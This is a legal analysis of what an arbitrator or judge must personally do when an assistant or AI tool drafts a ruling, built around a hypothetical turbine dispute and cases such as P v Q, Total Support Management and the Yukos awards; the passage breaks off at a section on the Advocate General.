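# What a human decision-maker must personally do when AI helps write a ruling

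## What the parties are owed when someone else drafts the decision

Arbitration is a private way of resolving disputes in which the parties agree to be bound by a decision, called an award, made by one or more arbitrators. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award. Arbitrators have long had help from assistants, and both arbitrators and judges now use AI tools to summarise files, research the law and draft rulings. Lawyers disagree about how much help an arbitrator or judge can accept before the decision is no longer their own.

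Suppose a supplier delivers a turbine five months late. The buyer claims damages for the delay, and the supplier answers that the buyer kept changing the specifications. A sole arbitrator hears both sides for three days. A month later, the arbitrator opens a complete forty-page draft award written by an assistant or an AI tool. It contains the history of the case, each side's arguments, findings of fact and a sum for the supplier to pay. The arbitrator reads it through, finds nothing to object to, and signs it.

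The turbine award meets the formal requirements in Article 31 of the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) that many countries use as the basis for their arbitration statutes. Article 31 requires an award to be in writing, carry the arbitrator's signature, a date and a place, and state reasons unless the parties have agreed to do without them. Whether the award is the arbitrator's decision depends on things the document does not show, such as what the arbitrator had read and whether the arbitrator had any view of the case before the draft arrived.

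### The mandate and the secretary

An arbitrator's mandate is to decide the case personally. Under the Model Law, the mandate ends early if the arbitrator becomes unable to perform it and withdraws, or if the parties agree to end it. A substitute must then be appointed under the same rules as the original arbitrator, so an arbitrator who falls ill cannot just pass the file to a capable colleague.

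The Model Law has no article on assistants and does not expressly ban arbitrators from delegating tasks that their mandate requires them to do themselves. The ban comes from court decisions, ethical guidelines and treatises. Its best-known statement is in Gary Born's treatise, which Mr Justice Popplewell quotes at length in the English High Court's *P v Q & Ors* (2017). Born writes that an arbitrator may not delegate the duty to decide the case, attend hearings and deliberations, or evaluate the parties' submissions and evidence. But he accepts that a tribunal secretary, often a junior lawyer from the presiding arbitrator's firm, may research the law, organise the evidence and sometimes draft portions of the award, provided that the arbitrators review the work carefully.

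These two positions are hard to reconcile, since a person can hardly draft the findings without evaluating some evidence. Popplewell dealt with this by separating process from function. A secretary may take part in the process of evaluating evidence, but the function remains with the arbitrators, each of whom must bring "personal and independent judgment" to the decision, taking account of the rival submissions and using reasonable diligence. On this view, an arbitrator may hear other people's opinions, as a judge hears a law clerk's, as long as the arbitrator personally decides. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the test depend entirely on what happens in the arbitrator's mind.

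### What a court can do about it

A party that suspects the arbitrator of signing someone else's decision has few remedies. Article 34 of the Model Law provides only one, an application to a court to set the award aside, and the party must bring it within three months of receiving the award. The court may cancel the award only if:

- a party lacked capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
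- a party had no proper notice or could not present its case;
- the award went beyond the dispute that the parties had submitted;
- the make-up of the tribunal, or its procedure, departed from the parties' agreement;
- the law does not allow arbitrators to decide that kind of dispute; or
- the award conflicts with the state's public policy.

A mistake of law or fact is not among the listed grounds for setting aside an award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the first reported judgment to set aside an award for delegation to AI, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court restated that under Quebec's similar code, the court may not ask whether the award is right, or even reasonable.

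So a party who objects to who wrote the award has to frame the objection as one about procedure. The party usually relies on the fourth ground, Article 34(2)(a)(iv), and argues that someone other than the agreed arbitrator decided the case. It can also argue that the tribunal in effect had an extra member whom nobody had appointed. The same ground appears in Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty under which courts enforce awards made in other countries. There it allows a court to refuse enforcement, but the award still stands elsewhere. Born and Salas (2024), in *Procedural Autonomy Under the New York Convention*, read the provision as confirming that the parties' agreement governs the procedure. If their agreement doesn't cover a point, the Convention applies the law of the country where the arbitration took place. When the agreement has no clause on drafting, the complaining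 party therefore has to argue from what the appointment itself implied or from that country's law.

Even a proven fault may not be enough to set an award aside. Courts generally also require materiality, meaning that the fault was serious or affected the outcome, but they disagree on how to test for it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the Quebec case, some courts ask whether the irregularity caused a party substantial injustice, while others want proof that the result would have been different without it. The drafting history of the Model Law points to a looser rule, under which a court could set an award aside however small the defect. The choice of test could decide the case for the turbine buyer or supplier, because it is hard to prove that an assistant wrote the findings and close to impossible to prove that the arbitrator would otherwise have found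 differently.

### Why the decision has to be personal

Lawyers usually give four reasons for the rule against delegation, but only some of them apply to judges.

The reason most particular to arbitration is that the parties chose the arbitrator. They can choose someone for technical knowledge, experience with evidence, or time to finish the job. As Sookman (2026) summarises the premise of the Quebec judgment, parties who select an arbitrator "are entitled to expect the arbitrator to make the decision". The argument is a little weaker where a court or institution made the appointment, though the parties will normally have agreed to that method too. Because the argument rests on consent, the parties can also agree to other arrangements, such as giving a secretary wide duties or dispensing with reasons altogether.

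Litigants in court do not choose their judge, so this reason does not apply to them. The corresponding reason for judges is that the law gives the power to decide to a particular office-holder, who must exercise it in person unless the law allows otherwise. Litigants have no general power to waive that requirement, so the rule is harder to relax for judges.

Whoever decides a case must also hear it. The classic American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan et al. v. United States et al* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. The agents alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing that argument, hearing or reading any of the evidence, or reading their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to staff. The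 Court held that the order was invalid if the agents could prove this. It distinguished the problem from ordinary delegation. If the Acting Secretary had also made the findings and the order, the question would have been whether the law allowed the Secretary to delegate the job. Instead, the Secretary had made the decision himself after someone else heard the argument. When the case returned two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States*, the Court repeated that the deciding officer "must consider and appraise the evidence".

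*Morgan* concerned an administrator with a quasi-judicial task, but the principle also covers judges and arbitrators. The fault in that case was the signing official's own omission, regardless of who or what filled the gap. An AI draft therefore can't be defended on the ground that a machine is not a rival decision-maker and so no one has usurped the official's role.

The third argument is that writing reasons tests the decision-maker's thinking. The Quebec Court of Appeal once observed, in a passage that Sheehan adopted, that anyone who decides cases knows that trying to justify a first impression often reveals that it was wrong. The Federal Judicial Center makes the same point in its writing manual for American judges: "in the writing lies the test of the thinking that underlies it". If the turbine arbitrator left the hearing convinced that the supplier was to blame for all five months,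 trying to write the paragraph on the third month might have turned up an email that did not fit, but an arbitrator who receives that paragraph ready-made does not have to try.

One argument for requiring written reasons rests on a psychological claim, that composing a justification catches errors which reading one does not. It applies to judges at least as much as to arbitrators. Of the arguments for written reasons, it is the one that a complete draft threatens most directly, and ordinary practice has already eroded it. Milner's *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts* examines the common justifications for letting American appeal courts write fewer opinions, including that law clerks write most opinions anyway. Written reasons also show the losing side why it lost. An assistant's text can do that perfectly well if it gives the grounds on which the arbitrator really acted.

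A single judge in Slovenia tried two people for theft, convicted them and retired without giving written reasons. Three years later, two judges who had taken no part in the trial wrote the reasons. In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the right to a fair trial, although nobody doubted that the right judge had chosen the outcome after hearing the case. The judgment shows that a properly chosen outcome does not excuse reasons written by people who never heard the evidence. Its facts are extreme, however, and it does not show that a judge may never sign a clerk's draft.

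The last reason is the confidentiality of deliberation, the private process by which a decision-maker gets from evidence and argument to an outcome. Quebec's code requires arbitrators to keep deliberations confidential, and the province's Court of Appeal has read this as a duty not to discuss a pending decision with third parties, so that the award reflects the opinion of the arbitrators alone. Judges deliberate in private for much the same purpose. Confidentiality is a weak objection to a secretary whom the parties have accepted and who keeps the tribunal's confidences, because nothing leaks. Its strength as an objection to an AI tool depends on the product. Sheehan warned that information entered into such a tool may resurface in answers to other users, which is a real danger with some services but not with a system that retains nothing. Confidentiality also hides most of the evidence that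 could show whether an arbitrator delegated.

### Seven tasks

"Deciding" covers too many tasks to be useful for comparing cases. An arbitrator may have studied every exhibit and checked no citations, or the reverse. The table divides the work into seven tasks, using the turbine dispute as the example. The list was made for this report and is not a legal test. Courts don't have to find that an arbitrator did all seven before upholding an award.

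| Task | In the turbine dispute |
|---|---|
| Know the record | Read the emails in which the buyer asked for changes, and not only a summary of them |
| Frame the issues | Settle whether the case turns on who caused the delay or on whether the supplier gave notice of it in time |
| Weigh the evidence | Choose between two site engineers who remember the same meeting differently |
| Choose the outcome | Hold the supplier liable for three of the five months |
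| Form the reasons | Work out why the other two months are the buyer's fault |
| Check the sources | Open the precedent cited on late notice, and confirm that it exists and supports the point |
| Sign and answer for the result | Put a name to the award and be able to explain and defend it |

Some of these tasks are easier to neglect than others. An arbitrator who has not chosen an outcome will probably know it. But they may not notice that they have left the framing to someone else, because a draft built around late notice will contain little about causation, and a line-by-line check covers only what the draft contains. A failure to check sources is the easiest for an outsider to prove, since anyone can look up a citation. The arbitrator may also have to answer for the result in practice. Under Article 33 of the Model Law, a party may ask the tribunal within thirty days to correct a slip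 in the award or, if both parties agree, to interpret a passage. An arbitrator who cannot explain why the award excuses two months rather than three would struggle to answer such a request.

### Typing, choosing and answering

Arguments over drafted decisions tend to mix up three questions: who typed the text, who chose the outcome, and who can answer for the reasons. The answers can differ in any combination. If the turbine arbitrator dictates the result and the grounds for it, and an assistant turns them into forty pages, the arbitrator has still done everything that matters. If the arbitrator decides for the buyer and asks an AI tool to find reasons, the outcome is the arbitrator's, but the reasons are at first only the tool's. They may become the arbitrator's if the arbitrator tests them by reading the evidence they rely on, striking out what does not persuade, and remaining willing to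 change the result if the grounds fail.

The arbitrator in the opening scene is harder to judge, because the award could be worded identically whether or not the arbitrator chose the outcome. If the arbitrator had studied the file and reached a view, and the draft happened to match it, reading and signing could be an honest adoption. But if the arbitrator had no view before reading the draft, the assistant or the machine may have chosen the outcome, and the arbitrator merely failed to find a reason against it.

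Proof of who wrote a decision therefore helps losing parties less than they hope. In the Yukos litigation, Russia accused an assistant of writing much of the awards. The Hague Court of Appeal held that linguists could identify a text's likely author but not on whose authority that author wrote, as Puertas and Álvarez report in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*. A challenger who wants to show who chose the outcome usually has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the hours each person billed or a misdirected email.

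## Court challenges over tribunal secretaries: P v Q and three others

P, the claimant in *P v Q*, had both kinds of evidence. P was facing claims of fraudulent misrepresentation and breach of warranty over a joint venture, before three arbitrators under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA). With the parties' agreement, the chairman had appointed as secretary a qualified lawyer who also worked as the chairman's legal adviser. In March 2016 P's lawyers emailed the tribunal about document production and asked for more time. The chairman meant to forward the email to the secretary, asking for "Your reaction to this latest", but sent it to a paralegal at P's law firm.

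P asked to see the tribunal's internal correspondence. The chairman declined, and P's application to the court for the documents also failed. The court thought arbitrators would have to disclose such papers only in "the very rarest of cases, if ever", according to Bird & Bird's *English court rules on the role of tribunal secretaries*. So P had to build its case on the email and the tribunal's fee records.

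### What P had to prove

P first challenged all three arbitrators before the LCIA. A panel of experienced arbitrators rejected the complaints about the secretary, but removed the chairman because of comments at a conference that cast doubt on his impartiality. P then asked the High Court of Justice to remove the other two, who had left the chairman to supervise the secretary. The arbitration was still under way, so there was no award to set aside.

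Section 24 of the Arbitration Act 1996 lets a court remove an arbitrator who has failed to conduct the proceedings properly, but only if the failure has caused or will cause substantial injustice. Mr Justice Popplewell applied a demanding standard from the official report on the bill, under which the conduct must go "beyond anything that could reasonably be defended". P also had to show that the tribunal might have decided differently without the failure, but not that it would have.

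P relied mainly on the hours that the arbitrators and the secretary had recorded for three procedural decisions:

| Decision | Chairman | Secretary | Co-arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing documents with a parallel arbitration | 8.6 | 9 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Refusing to pause the case | 10 | 14 | 2 and 4.75 |
| Making P account for its document searches | 45 | 33 | 10 and 13.5 |

P argued that the co-arbitrators had spent so little time on three decisions that they must have "effectively passed their pens" to the secretary. Popplewell looked at how much work each decision had needed. The parties had already agreed on most of the document-sharing question, and the six-page ruling postponed the rest. The tribunal needed only about three pages of analysis to refuse to pause the case, because it had worked out the principles seven months earlier. The ruling on document searches was long, but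 most of it summarised the parties' arguments, and the same reasons covered many categories of document. He concluded that the co-arbitrators had spent enough time on all three decisions.

The judge gave little weight to the secretary's hours. If the chairman had spent long enough to decide, it didn't matter that the secretary had sometimes spent longer. The same reasoning would work for software, which doesn't bill hours, because it depends only on whether the human spent enough time.

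The co-arbitrators explained that they had read the parties' papers and formed a preliminary view before the chairman sent his drafts. Nobody challenged their honesty, and Popplewell found nothing wrong with working that way. P's fallback argument was that the chairman had let the secretary decide and the co-arbitrators were answerable for it. Popplewell rejected this on the facts, and added that co-arbitrators who do their own job properly have no duty to police the chairman.

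P also failed to show injustice. It did not try to show that any of the three decisions might have gone the other way. After the chairman's removal, the new tribunal reconsidered all three without the secretary and let them stand. P said it had lost confidence in the arbitrators, but Popplewell held that loss of confidence is not in itself an injustice.

### Lawful help and best practice

Popplewell held that a secretary may analyse the parties' submissions and draft procedural orders unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A chairman may also ask what the secretary thinks of the merits of a procedural application. Popplewell therefore would not have inferred from the misdirected email that the chairman had given up the decision, even if the chairman had been asking for an opinion. The chairman said he had only wanted an update on outstanding issues, and Popplewell believed him.

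His advice was much stricter than his ruling. He wrote that best practice is to give the secretary no task that involves expressing a view on the substance of what the tribunal must decide. He thought a secretary's opinion could exert "inappropriate influence" on any tribunal, and perhaps more on arbitrators without judicial training than on judges used to working with law clerks. But ignoring this advice does not in itself mean that an arbitrator has failed to conduct the proceedings properly. The law requires the personal and independent judgment described earlier, along with reasonable diligence.

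A chairman who asks a secretary "who should win this application?" acts lawfully but unwisely, provided he then makes up his own mind. It is less clear how far this extends beyond procedural applications. Commentators such as Puertas and Álvarez cite *P v Q* in disputes about final awards, but P challenged only procedural decisions, which the LCIA's rules would have allowed the chairman to make alone. Popplewell quoted other authorities on drafting awards but did not have to decide the point himself.

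### A first draft of the whole award

A South African court had to decide whether an award could stand when the arbitrator's assistant had written the first draft. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with some forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the price of a pharmaceutical benefits business and dismissed both sides' claims. The sellers then received a fee schedule showing how much work his assistant, Dario Milo, had done. Milo had taken detailed notes, researched the law, discussed the merits with Reynolds and drafted the award. The sellers argued that the award was really Milo's and that Reynolds had committed misconduct or a gross irregularity, which are grounds for setting aside an award under South Africa's Arbitration Act.

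The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (Smalberger, 2002). The parties had accepted an assistant, and an hourly fee for him after Reynolds wrote that the case looked complex, but nobody had defined his tasks. The sellers said they had expected someone to do research and secretarial work. Smalberger answered that an assistant can't do useful research without understanding the issues and discussing the merits with the arbitrator, and that the results could logically take the form of a draft award. He treated the parties as having implicitly agreed to that kind of help.

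Smalberger could not uphold the award on implied agreement alone and also had to ask "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Reynolds said he had given Milo his views on the issues during the case and, at the end, told him what result he intended. Milo then offered to write a rough draft while Reynolds was away in Cape Town. Reynolds spent 15 hours on the draft, disagreed with parts of it and changed its structure. Some of this work was listed in his fee schedule as proof-reading, but he said it was substantial redrafting. The sellers had no evidence to the contrary and did not press hard for oral testimony, so the court accepted his account.

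Milo, now a partner at a Johannesburg law firm, recalls in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026) writing the draft from "Reynolds' views of the dispute" and under Reynolds's direction. Milo is hardly a neutral witness, and the article appeared 27 years after the event, but it agrees with Reynolds's affidavit that Reynolds reached his views before Milo wrote the draft.

The award contained a serious mistake. The buyer admitted owing about 1.8 million rand in interest on one instalment of the price. Reynolds found that the buyer had paid a later instalment by mistake, and allowed it to set the debt off against that payment. He could make that finding only if none of three alternative conditions for the later instalment had been met. Reynolds wrote that neither side relied on one of them, an earnings target, although the sellers' written argument had specifically raised it. Smalberger called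 the error "cardinal" but not gross, and an error of that sort is not a ground for setting an award aside. He did not consider whether it had started in Milo's draft. Even if it had, an experienced lawyer who had heard the witnesses and read the arguments spent 15 hours revising the text without correcting it, which suggests that a careful reader can miss an issue that the text treats as closed.

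### Arbitrators who were not lawyers

Unlike Reynolds, who could judge whether Milo had the law right, the arbitrators in an Italian construction dispute could not judge the law in their own award. Quimbee's *Sacheri (Italy) v. Robotto (Italy)*, a summary for law students, recounts that they had no legal training and brought in an attorney as an expert to write up the award, which went in Robotto's favour. Italian law required the arbitrators in this "formal" arbitration to decide according to legal rules. Sacheri argued that they understood only the technical side of construction and so could neither understand the award nor review it. The Genoa Court of Appeal still upheld the award.

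Sacheri won in the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. The award was set aside because the arbitrators had left the legal decision to an outsider. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* (2015) dates the judgment to 7 June 1989 and compares the case with the Yukos dispute. Sacheri had a big advantage over P and the South African sellers, who had to infer delegation from bills. If arbitrators can't follow the reasons in an award, a challenger doesn't need to show how many hours they spent reading them.

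A Swiss case with similar facts had the opposite outcome. A contractor and a building owner named an architect as sole arbitrator in their renovation contract and asked him to decide *ex aequo et bono*, by what is fair rather than by strict law. When a dispute arose, the architect hired two Geneva lawyers at his own expense, E as an adviser and F as a secretary. He ordered the contractor to pay about 2.5 million Swiss francs. The contractor complained that E had run the entire hearing and taken copious notes while the arbitrator had not, so two arbitrators had decided the case instead of one.

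The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the challenge on 21 May 2015, in decision 4A_709/2014. According to *Rol de los secretarios y asesores del tribunal arbitral* (Marguerat and Navarro Blakemore, 2017), the court reasoned that an arbitrator must know the case, deliberate and help to form the tribunal's position. A secretary may help to draft the award under the tribunal's control and direction, much as a court clerk does, and may attend hearings and deliberations for that purpose. Nothing in the hearing transcript or the rest of the file showed that E or F had gone beyond administrative work and advice on procedure. The contractor also did not object to E until the hearing and never formally challenged either lawyer.

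This was a generous reading of the facts. In his award, the architect acknowledged that the lawyers had advised him on the contractor's many objections, but also declared that he had reached the outcome "without influence or advice". Gessel-Kalinowska vel Kalisz (2021), in *The Problem of Padawan*, objects that E advised a non-lawyer on the law without the parties having a chance to comment. She thinks E should have had to meet the same standards of independence and impartiality as the arbitrator.

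The Italian and Swiss results are easier to reconcile when we compare what each tribunal had to decide. The Italian arbitrators had to apply the law and were unable to. The Swiss architect had to decide what was fair in a building dispute, which he was well qualified to do, and in the court's view he needed lawyers only to run the procedure. An arbitrator can therefore take expert help on peripheral matters, but must understand the central question well enough to notice when the helper is wrong.

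### What the parties' consent can do

In *P v Q* the parties accepted a secretary and set no limits on his work. In *Total Support Management* the court inferred the limits from a letter and an hourly rate. The Swiss court went further and held that the architect could appoint advisers without asking the parties, because they had agreed nothing about procedure. All three courts interpreted the parties' silence in the arbitrator's favour. A party that does not want an assistant to work on the award should say so at the start.

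Silence is weak evidence of consent when practitioners disagree about what secretaries should do. Popplewell cited a 2012 survey in which 45.2% of respondents favoured letting secretaries draft parts of the award and 38.7% favoured letting them analyse the parties' submissions. If fewer than half supported drafting even parts of an award, it is hard to believe that a party who says nothing has accepted a complete first draft. The last step in Smalberger's inference, from research to a draft award, therefore looks especially weak.

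Milo now argues that parties can give AI a more substantive role in arbitration, with transparency and informed consent. That is a stricter condition than the court imposed in his own case, where the sellers learned of the draft from a bill.

Smalberger was not entirely clear about how far the parties' consent can go. He wrote that an arbitrator alone must perform the duty to decide "unless the parties agree otherwise", and a few lines later that an assistant may "in no circumstances" usurp it. The two statements are consistent if the parties may choose a different decision-maker or give the assistant more tasks, but an assistant may never decide in the arbitrator's name. On that reading, the parties can allow an assistant to write a full first draft, but the arbitrator must still decide the case.

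### When the draft comes first

The table compares the four cases on the seven tasks. "Kept" means the court accepted that the arbitrators had done the task themselves, often because the challenger could not prove otherwise. The Italian column follows Sacheri's description of the arbitrators.

| Task | *P v Q* | *Total Support Management* | Swiss case | *Sacheri v Robotto* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
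| Know the record | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept on construction only |
| Frame the issues | Kept, with the secretary's analysis | Kept, but one issue missed | Kept, with advice on procedure | Legal issues given up |
| Weigh the evidence | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept on construction only |
| Choose the outcome | Kept | Kept, before the draft | Kept | Given up where it turned on law |
| Form the reasons | Shared | Shared, then redrafted | Shared | Given up on the law |
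| Check the sources | Not in dispute | Kept | Not in dispute | Unable to do it |
| Sign and answer for the result | Kept | Kept | Kept | Signed, but unable to explain the law |

Many arbitration lawyers summarize the law as allowing a secretary to draft so long as the arbitrator decides. Gessel-Kalinowska vel Kalisz defends a broad version, in which a secretary may write the entire first draft if it fully reflects the tribunal's will. In her example, an arbitrator tells the secretary what the tribunal has decided and asks for a draft of the operative part, the orders at the end of the award. Although this is the most important passage in the award, the secretary makes no decisions in drafting it.

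The example is convincing because the decision came first, as it did for Reynolds. The Swiss court's reference to "direction" suggests something similar. The co-arbitrators in *P v Q* said that once they had a clear view of their own, they needed only to check that the chairman "was on the same page as us". That is a reasonable way to review a draft, but only if the reviewer has already formed a view.

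It is less certain whether the chairman in *P v Q* reached a view before the secretary started writing. The chairman said that he edited the secretary's drafts and adopted them as his own before he circulated them. Popplewell made no finding on which came first, and his test did not require one. He described deciding as "often an iterative process", which allows for an arbitrator hearing a secretary's opinion first. So the lawyers' maxim probably still holds even if the arbitrator receives the draft before forming a view. But none of the four courts clearly approved an award made that way.

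Even if it is lawful, working in that order makes it harder for the arbitrator to decide independently, because the arbitrator forms a view while reading a finished argument for one side. Deciding independently is still possible, but the arbitrator has to go back to the evidence, work out the best case for the losing party and be willing to discard the draft. Reading the draft slowly for errors would not be enough. Popplewell believed that experienced judges can resist a junior's suggestions, and he may be right, but he cited no evidence.

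According to Puertas and Álvarez, the Hague court's Yukos decision seems to let secretaries draft even the substantive parts of an award, provided that the arbitrators give guidance beforehand and scrutinise the text afterwards. These two safeguards come from an earlier proposal by Polkinghorne and Rosenberg, who meant them only for procedural orders and the non-substantive parts of awards and would have barred secretaries from drafting the substantive parts. An arbitrator who has no view of the case can tell a secretary which issues to cover but not how to resolve them, so the later scrutiny is the only safeguard on how those issues are resolved.

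It also becomes harder to prove that the arbitrator decided. When the sellers accused Reynolds of signing Milo's award, he could describe what he had told Milo before leaving for Cape Town, and Milo could have contradicted him. The arbitrator in the turbine dispute gave no such instructions, so a court would have only the arbitrator's word that they decided while reading.

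## The Yukos awards: an assistant accused of writing the award

Russia faced this problem of proof when it challenged the largest sum international arbitrators had ever awarded. Like the challengers in England and South Africa, it relied on the tribunal's bills. It also hired two linguists to work out which passages the tribunal's assistant had written.

The dispute was over Yukos, once Russia's largest oil company, which went bankrupt in 2006 after the state pursued it for enormous tax arrears. Its majority shareholders, three companies registered abroad, began arbitrations against Russia in 2004 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. Yves Fortier, who presided, Charles Poncet and Stephen Schwebel heard the cases together in The Hague. On 18 July 2014 they issued three parallel awards ordering Russia to pay about US$50 billion. According to Vlas (2021),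 the Advocate General who later advised the Dutch Supreme Court on the case, their main finding was that Russia had used tax measures to bankrupt Yukos so that it could acquire the company's assets and remove its chairman, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a possible political opponent of President Putin.

### The assistant and his hours

In October 2005, at the first organisational hearing, Fortier told the parties that Martin Valasek would be the tribunal's assistant. According to Russia's writ, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog summarises, Fortier described the job as administrative help and liaison. The tribunal also had a secretary and an assistant secretary from the staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), the body in The Hague that administered the cases.

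The awards listed fees of €970,562 for Valasek and between €1.5 million and €2 million for each arbitrator. Because Valasek's hourly rate was less than half of theirs, Russia calculated that he had worked 3,006 hours, 40% to 70% more than each arbitrator. Only 381 of those hours came before the end of the hearings on jurisdiction. The other 2,625 were in the merits phase, when the tribunal heard the main dispute and wrote the final awards. The arbitrators averaged 1,661 hours each in that phase.

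Russia argued that administrative work could not explain these figures, since the two PCA officials had billed 5,232 hours for it. When Russia asked for a rough breakdown of Valasek's work, the PCA refused, citing the confidentiality of the tribunal's deliberations. Russia took the refusal as an admission that Valasek had taken part in the deliberations.

The hours are good evidence that Valasek did much more than the parties had been told, but they only weakly support the claim that the arbitrators did too little. On Russia's own figures, each arbitrator spent the equivalent of more than nine months of full-time work on the merits phase, and together they worked nearly twice as long as Valasek. In *P v Q*, Popplewell had asked whether the arbitrators spent enough time to decide for themselves, and the Yukos tribunal seems to meet that standard.

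### The linguists' evidence

Russia's linguists, Carole Chaski and Walter Daelemans, separately analysed the same three chapters of the final awards, on preliminary objections, liability and damages. They used software to compare the chapters with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators, looking for features characteristic of each possible author. Both reported more than 95% certainty that Valasek had written a large share of the chapters. Chaski put his share at 60–70% or more, and Daelemans at 41% or more.

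Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. But the shareholders said the two linguists also disagreed about which passages Valasek wrote. That is more damaging, because the two methods can't both be right about a passage they attribute differently.

The shareholders hired their own linguists, Malcolm Coulthard and Tim Grant, who objected that an award is a joint product. Suppose Fortier dictates the substance of a paragraph, Valasek writes it out, Schwebel cuts half of it and Poncet adds a sentence. The paragraph may still read like Valasek's work, and software that has to choose one of the four may well choose him. Grant later argued in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022) that linguists should validate their protocol for the question in the case, rather than a system in general. He had been an expert for one side, but the point is fair, because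 a method that reliably identifies the author of a letter may not work on a text that four people have edited.

The samples may also be unreliable. If assistants helped write an arbitrator's earlier awards, those awards are a poor guide to the arbitrator's own style.

Much of a long award summarises the parties' arguments. Even if the attribution were perfect, a percentage for a whole chapter would not separate those summaries from the tribunal's findings. Evidence that Valasek had written the paragraphs in which the tribunal chose between the two sides would have helped Russia more.

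### Russia's argument and the shareholders' reply

Russia's argument ran as follows:

1. Parties appoint arbitrators for their personal qualities, so arbitrators must do the substantive work themselves.
2. Sorting and summarising a file takes a fraction of the time that deciding takes, and other people handled the administration. Valasek must therefore have spent most of his hours on substantive work.
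3. An assistant may perhaps write memos summarising the facts and the law. But only the arbitrators may write the decisive parts of an award, because formulating the grounds is part of deciding.
4. An assistant could do more only with the parties' informed consent, and the tribunal never asked for it.
5. The arbitrators had therefore breached their mandate. The tribunal had also acquired a fourth member, although Dutch law requires an odd number of arbitrators.

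In *Pleading Notes Prof. A.J. van den Berg*, Russia's counsel, van den Berg (2016), urged the Hague District Court not to infer from the length of the awards that the tribunal had assessed the case properly. *The Fourth Man*, a blog post critical of the tribunal, quotes his claim that Valasek had spent his extra hours on tasks "exclusively and personally assigned to the arbitrators". According to van den Berg, these tasks included deliberating and formulating the grounds of the decision.

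George Bermann, a law professor at Columbia, supported the claim that drafting is deciding in an expert opinion for related American proceedings. He wrote that arbitrators generally regard it as impermissible for a secretary to produce "even a preliminary draft of substantive portions of an award", however carefully the tribunal reviews it. He cited a 2015 survey by Queen Mary University of London in which over 87% of respondents opposed the practice. *The Fourth Man* is sceptical of the survey because respondents may have had reasons not to be candid. Even candid answers would show only what arbitrators consider proper, but a court asked to set aside an award needs a rule that the tribunal broke.

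The shareholders replied that Valasek had played no part in the decisions, and they denied that he had written large parts of the three chapters. They argued that if he had contributed to the substance, he had done so under the supervision of the tribunal, which bore final responsibility, as Fortier had said.

Fortier went further when Venezuela raised the Yukos allegations while trying to disqualify him in an unrelated case. He stated that Valasek "did not write the tribunal's reasoning and conclusions". *The Fourth Man* calls this an evasion, since no part of the 600-page award is labelled "reasoning" or "conclusions". That is a little harsh, because readers would understand the ordinary meaning of "reasoning". But the statement doesn't establish who drafted which pages, and it is hard to reconcile with the linguists' results unless the linguists were badly wrong or Valasek wrote mostly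 summaries.

### The Dutch courts

The District Court never decided the complaint about Valasek because it set the awards aside on another ground in April 2016. Russia had signed the Energy Charter Treaty without ratifying it and, in the court's view, had not validly agreed to arbitrate.

The Hague Court of Appeal disagreed about the treaty and reinstated the awards in February 2020, so it had to address the argument about the assistant. It shared the doubts about the linguistic evidence. It observed that several people often write a joint decision, and that colleagues sometimes do more than suggest small cuts or insertions. It then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Valasek had contributed heavily to the three chapters, and still ruled against Russia.

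The court held that only a serious breach of the mandate could justify setting the awards aside. In the translation that Puertas and Álvarez use, such a breach would exist if "the substantive decisions relevant to the arbitral awards had been delegated", or if Valasek had held "final responsibility" for parts of the awards. Otherwise, the tribunal could choose how much to use an assistant for drafting, unless the parties had agreed on limits. But the arbitrators had to make the substantive decisions themselves, without influence from third parties.

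That last condition sounds stricter than English law, since Popplewell allowed a chairman to ask for a secretary's opinion. The condition made no difference here because Russia could not prove influence. The court pointed out that nobody had established that the arbitrators decided after Valasek delivered his drafts. If they had decided first, the drafts could not have influenced them.

The court also rejected Russia's distinction between memos and draft awards. The awards consisted largely of summaries of the parties' positions, so a memo that even Russia would have allowed could have ended up in the text. This argument works well for the summaries but less well for the findings, where the tribunal had to say which side was right and why. As for the assistant's hours, the court thought that sorting a file of this size would take a lot of time, even though the parties had organised their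 material carefully.

The court accepted that an assistant's draft may be slanted or incomplete even if the arbitrators gave detailed instructions, so they have to check it "for correctness and completeness". But it mattered only that the arbitrators had decided "to assume responsibility for the draft versions of Valasek", with or without amendments. Russia had not alleged that they adopted the drafts uncritically, so the court did not have to decide what would follow if they had.

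The court found that if Fortier had introduced Valasek only as an assistant and contact person, as Russia said, the tribunal had failed to inform the parties fully about his work. It did not consider this serious enough to set the awards aside.

The least satisfying part of the judgment is the court's refusal to hear Valasek, whom Russia had offered to call to testify about his hours and his contribution to the decisions. The court had already assumed that he wrote much of the text, and it thought Russia had not given enough facts to support the claim that he helped to decide. But Russia lacked those facts largely because the tribunal and the PCA would not release them, and Valasek was one of the few people who could have supplied them. The refusal is defensible, because if a large bill were enough to make an assistant testify, many losing parties would try it, and deliberations would not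 stay confidential for long. But refusing such testimony also means that a real delegation would probably go undiscovered.

### The Advocate General and the end of the case

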